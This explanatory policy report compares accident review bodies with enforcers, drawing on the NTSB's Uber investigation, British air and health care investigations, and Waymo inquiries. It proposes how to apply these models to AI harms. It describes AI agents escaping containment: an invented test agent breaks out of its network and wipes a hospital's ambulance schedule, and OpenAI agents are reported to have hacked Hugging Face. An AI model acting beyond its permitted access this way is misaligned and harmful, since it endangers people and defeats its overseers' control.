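# Review Bodies for Serious AI Harms and Their Relation to Enforcement

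## What review bodies do and what they leave to enforcers

After an air crash, an avoidable death in hospital or a large cyberattack, many governments have one organisation work out what happened and recommend changes, while others decide whether anyone broke the law and what the penalty should be. Countries and industries divide these jobs differently. In 2026, legislators and regulators faced the choice of how to divide them for artificial intelligence (AI), after systems from several of the largest AI companies broke into other organisations' computers.

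An invented case shows how much the work of review bodies differs from that of enforcers. An AI company is testing an unreleased agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers by itself. The test network should have no route to the internet, but someone has left one open. The agent uses it to get into a hospital's computers and wipes the night's ambulance schedule. A patient waits four hours for a transfer and dies. A week earlier, an engineer had written to a colleague that the network "looked leaky", but neither of them did anything about it.

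An accident investigator would ask why the route was open, why the message led to no action, why the hospital had no spare copy of the schedule, and whether other companies' test networks have the same weakness. An inspectorate would ask which security rules applied to the company, whether it had followed them, and what it must repair before testing starts again. A prosecutor, who needs a defendant, would ask whether a particular person or the company itself knew of the risk and carried on, and whether the state could prove it in a criminal court. The lawyer for the patient's family would have to show that the company owed the patient a duty of care and that its breach of that duty caused the death, and then calculate the loss. All of them would ask for the same server logs and want to talk to the engineer.

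### The terms

The investigator in this story works for a review body, which is a board, committee or team that establishes what happened in an incident and makes findings or recommendations but has no power to punish. Enforcers, such as prosecutors, attorneys general and regulators, can impose penalties or orders, or ask a court for them. An inspectorate is also an enforcer. It is the public authority that checks compliance in a sector and can impose or request corrective or disciplinary measures. The family's lawyer belongs to neither group, but may want the review body's files as much as a prosecutor does.

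A referral is the formal passing of a case from a review body to an enforcer. Prosecutors can also open a case without a referral, for example after reading about the ambulance schedule in a newspaper. Compelled access is a legal power to demand documents, testimony, data or use of a model, for example by subpoena. A review body without this power has to rely on what the company chooses to show it.

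Protected evidence is easy to confuse with a safe harbour. Protected evidence is material given to a review body, with legal bans or limits on others obtaining or using it. A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who report an incident under set conditions. If the engineer's interview is protected evidence, the prosecutor cannot read it but may still bring charges on other proof. A safe harbour would reduce or remove the engineer's penalty even if everyone could read the interview.

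A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The case would have been a near miss if a night clerk had noticed the empty schedule in time. Near misses matter to investigators because there are so many. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Enforcers usually have little to do with near misses because nobody has suffered a loss.

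### Why keep the jobs apart

Aviation's written rules clearly separate safety investigation from enforcement. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, sets the international standards for accident investigation. *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, an explainer from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, gives prevention as the sole objective and rules out any concern with blame or liability. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) adds that any proceedings to apportion blame must be separate from the safety investigation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) adopts the same objective. These rules don't prevent prosecution, but they leave it to other bodies.

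The basic argument for keeping interviews from prosecutors is that people speak more freely when nobody will use their words to punish them. If a prosecutor can read an engineer's interview transcript, a good lawyer will advise the engineer to say very little, and the investigator may never learn why nobody acted on a warning. The British government gave this reason when it proposed a confidential "safe space" for a new national health care investigator. The Department of Health's *Providing a 'safe space' in healthcare safety investigations* (2017) argued that staff would give fuller and more candid accounts in confidence if investigators used them only to improve safety. Whether such protection also brings in more reports is a separate empirical question.

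Wei and Heim reach a similar conclusion by studying the design of reporting systems. They reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that systems meant to serve both learning and accountability are rare, because the two aims usually call for opposite design choices. For example, few companies will voluntarily report their own failures to an agency that can fine them. They suggest building more than one system, each with a single aim.

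Conflicts of interest matter as well as candour. Suppose the inspectorate had passed the test network as secure in the spring. Its own decision would then be among the possible causes of the death, and it would have a reason not to examine that decision closely. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports that might reflect badly on them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run, makes the stronger claim that where operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The paper generalises from aviation and offers this as an analogy for AI.

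Enforcers also tend to investigate only within their own sector. Scott Morrish, whose son Sam died avoidably in an English hospital, described the effect to Parliament in the Joint Committee on the Draft Health Service Safety Investigations Bill's *Oral evidence* (2018). The family had gone through their own doctor, an out-of-hours doctor and a telephone advice line before they reached the hospital. He said regulators and complaints bodies each looked inside their own silo, and he wanted an investigator free to follow the causes wherever they led. Someone investigating the ambulance case would need the same freedom, since the case runs from an AI company's network to a hospital's backup arrangements, and probably no single inspectorate covers both.

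Proposals for an AI equivalent draw on arguments like these. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations.

### What separation can cost

One objection to promising secrecy is that a review body can end up keeping the facts it collects from the public. A company that has harmed the public owes it an explanation. When a patient dies, the family wants to know what happened and may want somebody held responsible.

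The British consultation drew 145 responses, over 60% of which supported a safe space for the national investigator. Professionals and staff generally favoured confidentiality, while patients, their advocates and the regulators worried that it could become a way to evade accountability. There was less support for letting hospitals run protected investigations into their own failures. According to the Department of Health, patients thought hospitals could use these investigations to escape blame, and staff were concerned that their employers could make them incriminate themselves.

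Peter Walsh, who ran the charity Action against Medical Accidents, made the fullest case against the plan at the 2018 hearing. He told the Joint Committee on the Draft Health Service Safety Investigations Bill that the draft bill banned sharing any information from an investigation, with numerous exceptions but none for the patient or family. He said it also stopped families from using the final report's findings of fact in a civil claim. Walsh predicted that families who had been willing to wait for an investigation would go straight to a lawyer, so a measure meant to reduce conflict would increase it. Morrish, a bereaved father, disagreed about the national body because he expected it to put everything relevant into its report, which the family would read. Both men opposed giving the same protection to local investigations.

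Their disagreement narrows once witness statements are separated from other evidence. Walsh conceded that there might be a credible case for treating witness interviews differently, but he objected that the ban covered everything else too. In the invented case, the server logs and the engineer's message existed before any investigator arrived, and a prosecutor could get them from the company by ordinary means. A law that barred access to them because a review body also held copies would deprive enforcers of evidence they would otherwise have had. The interview is different because the witness might not have spoken frankly without a promise of confidentiality.

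The Department of Health took a fairly similar approach in 2017. It planned to protect material that the investigation itself generated, such as transcripts, witness statements and draft analyses, but the High Court could still order disclosure. The parliamentary committee recommended wider protection, covering any information and material disclosed to the investigator, according to a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve. But it also expected reports to be detailed enough for families to understand what went wrong and why.

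Even narrow protection withholds a confidential interview from the prosecutor when it is the only proof that a manager knew about the open route. The family may then learn from a published report that someone knew and will face no charge. Supporters of separation sometimes answer with the idea of a "just culture", in which staff can report and give evidence without unfair blame for doing what a reasonable person would have done in their place. This idea covers honest mistakes but gives no guidance on what to do when a protected interview describes recklessness, which is the hard case for any law of this type.

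### Five questions to ask of any review body

Titles reveal little, since one board can have subpoena powers and another can depend on invitations. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. What triggers a review? Some bodies have a duty to act and others choose. The US National Transportation Safety Board, under rules in NTSB (2022), must investigate listed kinds of transport accident and any other that it judges catastrophic or part of a recurring problem. For the English health investigator, the government's planning figure was about 30 full investigations a year, which makes selection a large part of the job. The definition of an incident matters too. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened, leaving out near misses, while California's law reaches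 some dangerous behaviour by a model before anyone is hurt. In practice most AI incidents go without a formal inquiry. *What Comes After Harm* (2025) found one in 357 of the cases it studied, about a third. Regulators and other government bodies led 220 of these investigations, media organisations 77 and AI companies 72.

2. What access can the body compel? NTSB investigators can subpoena witnesses and records, enter the accident site and take possession of wreckage. The EU's scientific panel on general-purpose AI has no comparable power: it can raise concerns, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that it cannot independently compel access or require anyone to act on what it finds. An AI case may also call for something that wreckage does not, which is the chance to run the model again.

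3. Who else may use its evidence? The answer can differ for the state and for the victim. Connecticut has authorised a pilot, from 2027 to 2030, in which independent organisations will assess whether AI models meet risk standards. As *The Law of Stop* describes it, the resulting evidence is admissible in certain private suits over injury or property damage, and the state cannot use it in civil or administrative enforcement. Walsh's complaint about the English bill was nearly the reverse, that the injured family could not use the findings in its own claim. The Connecticut scheme concerns verification rather than accident review, but it shows that a legislature can choose whom to shut out.

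4. What effect do its findings have? The transport board can only recommend, and new aviation rules have to come from the Federal Aviation Administration. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, both investigates and makes rules. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, after which the commission began a research programme that led to new fire safety rules in 1980. Combining the jobs removed a handover, though the rules still took five years. At the weak end, findings may go nowhere at all. Under the EU's AI Act the provider of an AI system investigates its own incident, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement that it report the result.

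5. Who can appoint, fund or dismiss it? England came close to losing its health investigator this way. A government review in July 2025 recommended moving the functions of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body into the Care Quality Commission, the inspectorate for health care, and ministers put the change into a bill. The health secretary told the Commons that it would simplify the patient safety landscape, as James, Llewelyn and colleagues, in *Streeting calls on Government to ‘face down’ powerful interests over NHS data*, reported. Patient safety managers feared conflicts of interest and doubted that staff would go on speaking openly to an investigator housed inside an inspectorate, even with the legal protections intact, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The government dropped the plan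 in October 2026, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet now has the body keeping its status in legislation. It had no enforcement powers to abuse and no scandal to answer for in this dispute. Its position depended on the ministry that sponsors it and on a vote in Parliament.

### What "post-deployment" covers

For the review of harm, it is useful to define "post-deployment" as after a system has acted on the world, whether or not it has been released to customers. The term ordinarily means after release to customers, and Sidhu and colleagues use it roughly that way when they limit incident monitoring to systems already in production. That meaning would exclude the invented case, in which the agent had no customers but the patient still died. The broader definition covers damage done by a released product, by a model that a company uses only in-house,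 and by a test that reaches other people's computers. In one such test, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as reported in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Some existing rules already cover more than a model's public use. California's SB 53 regulates frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the safety frameworks the law requires must assess catastrophic risk from a model's internal use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the incident duties of developers who sign it last for a model's whole life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

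Approving models before release is a different job from reviewing harms. An authority that approves models has to predict how they will behave from test results, and it is an enforcer if it can refuse permission. Sidhu and colleagues observe that tests before release check for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, whereas real use produces others. A review body starts from one of those other failures, with logs, witnesses and damage to examine. It may conclude that the company's tests should have caught the fault, but it has no say in whether the next model goes on sale.

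## The US transport safety board and the 2018 Uber self-driving death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona (KPBS, 2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal review body whose design later bills have copied, spent 20 months working out why the car had not stopped. Separately, Arizona prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime.

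### How the Board works

Congress created the Board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and moved it out in 1974. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress moved it because the department runs and regulates so much of the transport system that an accident may well expose the department's own failings. The president nominates the five members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them.

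A recent aviation case shows why the move mattered. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The Board found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and attributed this to poor training, guidance and oversight in Boeing's factory. It also listed the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as a contributor because the FAA's surveillance and audits had not made Boeing fix a repeated problem.

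The U.S. Code's *General authority* and the section after it require the Board to investigate civil aircraft accidents and let it write the rules on who must report them. The Board chooses which road crashes to investigate. It learned of the Tempe crash the next day and sent specialists in road and vehicle factors, human performance and onboard recorders.

The Board can subpoena records and witnesses, but much of its technical knowledge comes through the party system. Under this system, companies and public agencies connected to the accident join the inquiry as "parties" and supply data and people who understand the equipment. The parties in Tempe were Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber provided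 a comprehensive set of data from the trip and played back the sensor record of the last seconds. An outsider would have struggled to reconstruct a proprietary driving system without that help.

Relying on the parties to an investigation makes the Board somewhat dependent on companies with an interest in its findings. Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted brakes would have performed, and Uber ran the simulation showing that its revised software would have prevented the crash. The Board labelled both as the companies' work and noted that Volvo's model assumed perfect sensors. Parties help to establish the facts, but the Board decides the cause. The statute explicitly allows other federal agencies to take part in an investigation but not in the decision on probable cause.

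The Board's formal conclusion is a statement of "probable cause", usually with a list of contributing factors. The Board's rules describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties", and it does not assign fault or blame. It can still publish a finding that a company had an inadequate safety culture, but the finding itself does not impose a fine or revoke a licence.

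When the Board issues a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the U.S. Code gives the Secretary 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The Secretary must include a timetable for anything accepted and reasons for anything refused, and the Board must publish the exchange online. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) sets a 30-day deadline for answering urgent recommendations. The statutory duty to reply does not apply to the companies and states that also receive recommendations, but the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks recipients to meet the same deadlines.

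According to the Board's annual report, recipients have adopted 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed since 1967. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, though in aviation the split was 17 to 8. These figures somewhat overstate how often recipients follow the Board's advice, because they leave out recommendations that are still open, the Board grades the responses itself, and a recipient can get an acceptable grade for doing something other than what the Board asked.

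When a regulator resists a recommendation, the Board can go to Congress. It has long wanted the FAA to require cockpit equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and the Board's simulation indicated that such equipment would have given the airliner's crew a first warning 59 seconds before impact. In a letter released by NTSB (2026), the Board's members told two House committees that they could not support the ALERT Act, a bill on the collision, partly because it omitted this requirement.

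The Board also has a role in enforcement. Pilots and mariners can appeal to it when the FAA or the Coast Guard acts against their certificates, and the Board decides whether the action should stand. It received 284 aviation certificate appeals in 2025.

### The boundary in law

Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a Board report in a civil action for damages over a matter mentioned in the report. If Herzberg's relatives had sued Uber, they could not have shown a jury the Board's findings on the company's safety culture. Peter Walsh objected to much the same restriction in the English health care bill.

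The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2010) applies the ban only to the Board's accident report, which contains the probable cause, and not to a factual accident report, which contains the results of the investigator's work. Litigants therefore have a reason to rely on the facts and leave out the conclusions, but they can get this wrong. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court in Washington State struck out a Board report and parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. The side opposing this had argued unsuccessfully that factual information from an investigation is admissible, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

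The section covers only suits for damages, so it does not keep a Board report out of a criminal trial. The statute also does not close the Board's files to enforcers. Other agencies may still investigate the same accident and question the same witnesses, and they and the Board must exchange appropriate information in good time. This protection is much weaker than what the British "safe space" plan offered.

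The Board's investigation of a road, rail, air or pipeline accident normally has priority over those of other federal agencies. The Board must give up that priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, notifies it that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. It may still continue its own investigation. When a federal law enforcement agency only suspects such an act and tells the Board, the Board must make sure the evidence is preserved.

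The test for handover is intent, so a bomb on an aircraft would meet it, but a driver watching television or a company carelessly removing a safeguard would not. The rule is therefore of little use in the cases AI developers are most likely to produce, where the question is whether someone was reckless or negligent.

It also concerns only federal agencies, whereas local police and state prosecutors deal with most road deaths. Until 2024 the statute said only that the Board selected road accidents to investigate "in cooperation with a State". In May 2024 Congress moved towards more sharing between investigators and enforcers in these cases. The amendment, set out in Counsel Stack's *General authority*, has the Board investigate concurrently with the state and requires the two to coordinate so that both get the information they need in time. This expressly includes the state's criminal and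 enforcement work.

### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. A single operator sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car was doing about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone when its radar picked up Herzberg, some 350 feet ahead.

The system was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it also discarded the record of her movement across the road, which it needed to predict where she was going. The Board reconstructed the sequence from the car's data.

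| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
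| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; system recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |

Uber had deliberately added the pause between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact. It called this "action suppression" and used it because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. For one second, the system held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't tell the operator it was doing so. It would then brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before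 the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber's design switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. Both companies told the Board that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated its braking system's response to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Although the simulations assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the outcome, the results suggest that Uber removed a useful safeguard without replacing it with an equivalent.

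Cabin video showed the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. She told the Board's investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that point, and records Tempe police obtained from streaming companies showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

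The Board used the police's records and published the safety driver's statement alongside them, where any prosecutor could read it. Britain's "safe space" rules would normally have kept the statement confidential.

### The Board's findings

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It based this partly on a police test in which an officer at the wheel spotted a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet. The officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for someone, so 637 feet is a high estimate of how far away an operator would have seen the pedestrian.

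The Board then listed Uber's failings as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and inadequate measures against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut this to one so that it could run more cars. Managers could check the cabin video but seldom did. They had reason to know about the problem, because between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules and dismissed nine of them. The Board found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

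The Board also named two other factors in the crash: Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing automated cars, and the Board criticised it for still having no safety-focused approval process 20 months after the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable" and urging NHTSA to write proper rules.

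The Board made six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It also asked a national association of motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to finish building a safety management system. The Board sent NHTSA its two recommendations on 11 December (NTSB, 2019), and NHTSA replied on 6 March, just within the 90-day deadline (NHTSA, 2020).

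By then Uber had changed a good deal. It stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor ordered a suspension of its testing a week later. When it resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph, it had two people in each car, Volvo's automatic braking switched on and no suppression period. The Board's investigators had raised safety problems with Uber during the inquiry, which is one advantage of including the company in the investigation. But Uber had also commissioned internal and external reviews, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the Board.

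### The criminal case

In March 2019, before the Board published its report, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. That office was handling the case in place of the Maricopa County prosecutors. The case then went back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

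The criminal case decided whether the operator was legally responsible for her actions, which the Board had no power to decide. It took five years, and because it ended in a plea, no trial examined the choices that had left her alone in the car with the emergency braking disabled. A prosecutor could prove her inattention from the video and the streaming records without explaining those choices.

The Board's explanation was limited to the company. None of the Board's 19 findings concerns an individual manager, or covers who decided to remove the second operator and what warnings that person had heard. The Board's report also carried no penalty for Uber. The governor's suspension was a sanction, but he imposed it eight days after the crash, well before either inquiry could establish what had gone wrong.

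Like the prosecutors, the Board put the operator first, and its conclusion lists Uber's decisions only as contributing factors. But its reasoning is more favourable to her than that order suggests. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and held that Uber's safety culture had helped to create the conditions for it. A defence lawyer could cite that in asking for a lighter sentence, and section 1154(b) would not prevent it. Excluding a review body's findings from criminal cases can therefore hurt defendants as well as prosecutors.

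### Robotaxis and school buses

Since January 2026 the Board and NHTSA have both been investigating Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business. Some of Waymo's driverless cars have driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 cases by late January.

NHTSA opened an investigation in the autumn of 2025. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and announced a voluntary recall in December, but the violations continued, and the Board opened its own inquiry in Austin on 23 January 2026. Waymo's safety chief told reporters that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). On 23 January,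 a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Both agencies are also investigating that collision.

According to the Board's preliminary findings, which Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarised in March, a Waymo car in Austin stopped on 12 January for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Because a person gave the wrong answer, a recall that only updates the car's software might not prevent another such error, though the software arguably should not have needed help.

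Meanwhile, in November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which summarises the agency's filing, adds that most of the incidents identified in the earlier investigation happened after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA will examine whether the recall fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Board also investigates causes, but it cannot act on safety defects as NHTSA can.

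Both of the Board's inquiries were still open in March. When the Austin inquiry began, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it was expected to take 12 to 14 months, which points to a final report in early 2027. On that schedule, Waymo will have carried out one recall, and NHTSA will have begun to question it, before the Board explains why the cars passed the buses.

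## Protected evidence in British air accident and health care investigations

In Britain, the police cannot obtain what a pilot tells air accident investigators unless the High Court orders its release. The rule comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which lists the records that countries should reserve for accident investigation. English law now gives similar protection to evidence from investigations of harm in health care.

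### The records that Annex 13 protects

Paragraph 5.12 of the annex contains the list. The version that ICAO's council adopted in February 2016 covers:

- cockpit voice recordings, cockpit film and transcripts of either
- statements that investigators take from witnesses
- communications between people involved in operating the aircraft
- medical or private information about people involved in the accident
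- air traffic control recordings and their transcripts
- the investigators' own analysis and opinions
- drafts of the final report

Cockpit recordings get the most protection. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) explains that the rule applies to them from the moment of the accident, whoever holds them. It applies to the other records only while investigators hold them, so the police can still ask an airline for its own messages to the crew. Flight data recorders, which log details such as speed and height, are not on the list.

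Each country names a "competent authority", often a court, that can release a listed record only if the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm, at home and abroad, to the current investigation and future ones. The effect abroad matters because investigators in other countries may stop sharing evidence with a country that doesn't protect it.

The final report is public, but ICAO objects to courts using the report's analysis and conclusions to decide who was liable. Investigators sometimes have to rely on hypotheses, and what they call a "causal factor" may not be a cause in law. The annex recommends that countries consider running a separate investigation for legal purposes, letting courts use only the factual parts of the report, or keeping the whole report out of evidence. The US rule barring the transport board's reports from damages suits is a limited version of the last option.

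### What the police obtained after the Shoreham crash

On 22 August 2015, a Hawker Hunter jet about 60 years old crashed onto a main road while performing a stunt at the Shoreham air show in West Sussex, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived with injuries. Sussex Police began a criminal investigation and took about 330 statements. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), Britain's review body for aviation, ran a separate inquiry, and the police wanted some of the material it had collected.

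The police first applied to the Crown Court under the ordinary law on obtaining evidence, but withdrew on learning that only the High Court could order disclosure. Their High Court application was apparently the first of its kind in England and Wales, according to the judgment in *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016). The transport secretary, whose department includes the AAIB, left the decision to the court but warned that disclosure would harm future investigations. The British Airline Pilots Association opposed the application. The judges excluded even the police from the last part of the hearing, as they would when a government asks to keep evidence secret in the public interest.

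The court refused to release the statements Hill had made to the AAIB and thought it "almost inconceivable" that such statements could ever be disclosed. It reasoned that disclosure would make future witnesses less candid. It also considered disclosure unfair, because the AAIB can compel people to answer and has no clear practice of giving a caution, the warning to suspects that their answers may become evidence. The police remained free to interview Hill themselves, and the court understood that they had done so.

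The second reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on predicting how future witnesses will behave. The court called the deterrent effect "serious and obvious" but cited no study of it. It had also considered a Canadian case in which an appeal court noted that nobody had produced evidence of a chilling effect and upheld the release of a cockpit recording for a civil suit. The English court decided that the foreign cases depended on their own facts or on local law.

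The court did release film from two cameras in the cockpit. The aircraft had no flight recorder, so the film was a valuable record of the flight. The pilots' association argued that pilots might stop carrying cameras if the police could get the footage. The court disagreed because pilots would still have their own reasons to film themselves. These cameras were there for leisure and private commercial reasons, and the film was apparently meant for a broadcast. The judges contrasted them with cockpit voice and flight data recorders, which the law normally requires operators to carry. A Scottish court had released a recording of that kind in 2015, but said it was not setting a precedent.

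The police also asked for reports of test flights by a specialist pilot and engineering reports on the state of the aircraft. The court refused both requests for reasons it gave in a confidential annex. During the hearing, the police dropped their request for the AAIB's speed calculations and a laboratory report. The judges agreed with this decision, partly because the police could investigate those matters themselves and partly because the AAIB was going to publish the relevant reports.

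The order allowed the police to show the film only to their experts, prosecutors, defendants and the defendants' lawyers, and required them to return it when the criminal case ended. At the trial the jury watched it as a split-screen montage. The defence raised the question of whether cognitive impairment had affected Hill's flying, and experts gave evidence on it. The jury acquitted him on all counts on 8 March 2019.

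The police later returned the footage but kept copies. According to a 2022 High Court judgment, the chief constable accepted that keeping them was a serious breach of the order. The breach could reasonably worry a witness deciding how far to trust a court's conditions.

### The Norfolk ruling and repeat investigations

Coroners investigate violent and unexplained deaths in England and Wales, so they often examine the same events as accident investigators. In March 2014 a helicopter crash in Norfolk killed four people, and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated and reported on it. *A Coroner's power to order disclosure of documents* (Pooley, 2016) describes how, during the inquests, the coroner ordered the AAIB to hand over the cockpit recording or a transcript, and fined it when it did not comply.

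The High Court quashed the coroner's notices and fines because only the High Court could order such disclosure, according to New Law Journal's *Coroner* (2016). UK Human Rights Blog's *Duplication in inquests* (2016) reported that the judges also discussed the need to avoid duplicating earlier investigations. They regarded the AAIB as the independent body with the most expertise in the causes of air accidents, so a coroner should not reopen its findings without credible evidence that its investigation was incomplete or flawed.

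This spares witnesses and families a second technical inquiry by someone less qualified. But a family that doubts the AAIB's conclusions needs evidence of a flaw before the coroner can re-examine them, and may not be allowed to see the material most likely to reveal one.

The coroner investigating the eleven Shoreham deaths later asked to use protected material, including cockpit film, that had already been shown in open court at the 2019 criminal trial over the same deaths. The High Court refused in 2022, as UK Inquest Law Blog's *A Coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation* explained.

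### The health investigator's powers and its duty of secrecy

In 2017 the government created a health care investigator modelled on the accident investigators. Its successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), began work under its own statute in October 2023. HSSIB investigates incidents in England that have implications for patient safety, and the law excludes determining blame or liability from its purpose. HSSIB normally chooses its own cases, though the health secretary can direct it to take one.

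Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, HSSIB investigators can enter any premises in England except private homes, copy documents, remove equipment and summon people to answer questions. Anyone who obstructs them, ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse or knowingly gives them false information can be fined.

However, people can refuse to give HSSIB answers that might incriminate them. The High Court mentioned no such exemption when it described the AAIB's powers. The argument about unfairness that helped Hill is therefore weaker in health care. The argument about candour matters more, because investigators who can't compel a damaging admission have to persuade someone to volunteer it.

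HSSIB and its staff must not disclose "protected material", which is anything they hold for their investigations that relates to a patient safety incident and is not already lawfully public. A person who knowingly or recklessly discloses this material commits an offence if they know or suspect that the law prohibits the disclosure. The definition is much broader than the Department of Health's 2017 plan, which covered only material that the investigation itself generated.

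This ban binds HSSIB but not the hospital, so the breadth of the definition matters less than it seems. The police can still ask a hospital for its own copy of a patient's notes. But if investigators have taken the only example of a faulty pump, the pump is protected material for as long as they hold it.

Schedule 14 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* sets out the main exceptions:

- The chief investigator can share material with outsiders when an investigation requires it.
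- The chief investigator can pass on material needed to investigate or prosecute offences against the scheme itself, such as lying to HSSIB or leaking its files.
- The chief investigator can warn someone who is able to deal with a serious and continuing risk to a patient or the public, but can disclose only as much as that person needs.
- Anyone can apply to the High Court, which can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh any deterrent effect on future witnesses and any harm to efforts to improve safety.

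Ministers can add exceptions by regulation, but not for a particular incident. HSSIB can also include protected material in a published report if it decides that the benefit to patients outweighs the same two harms.

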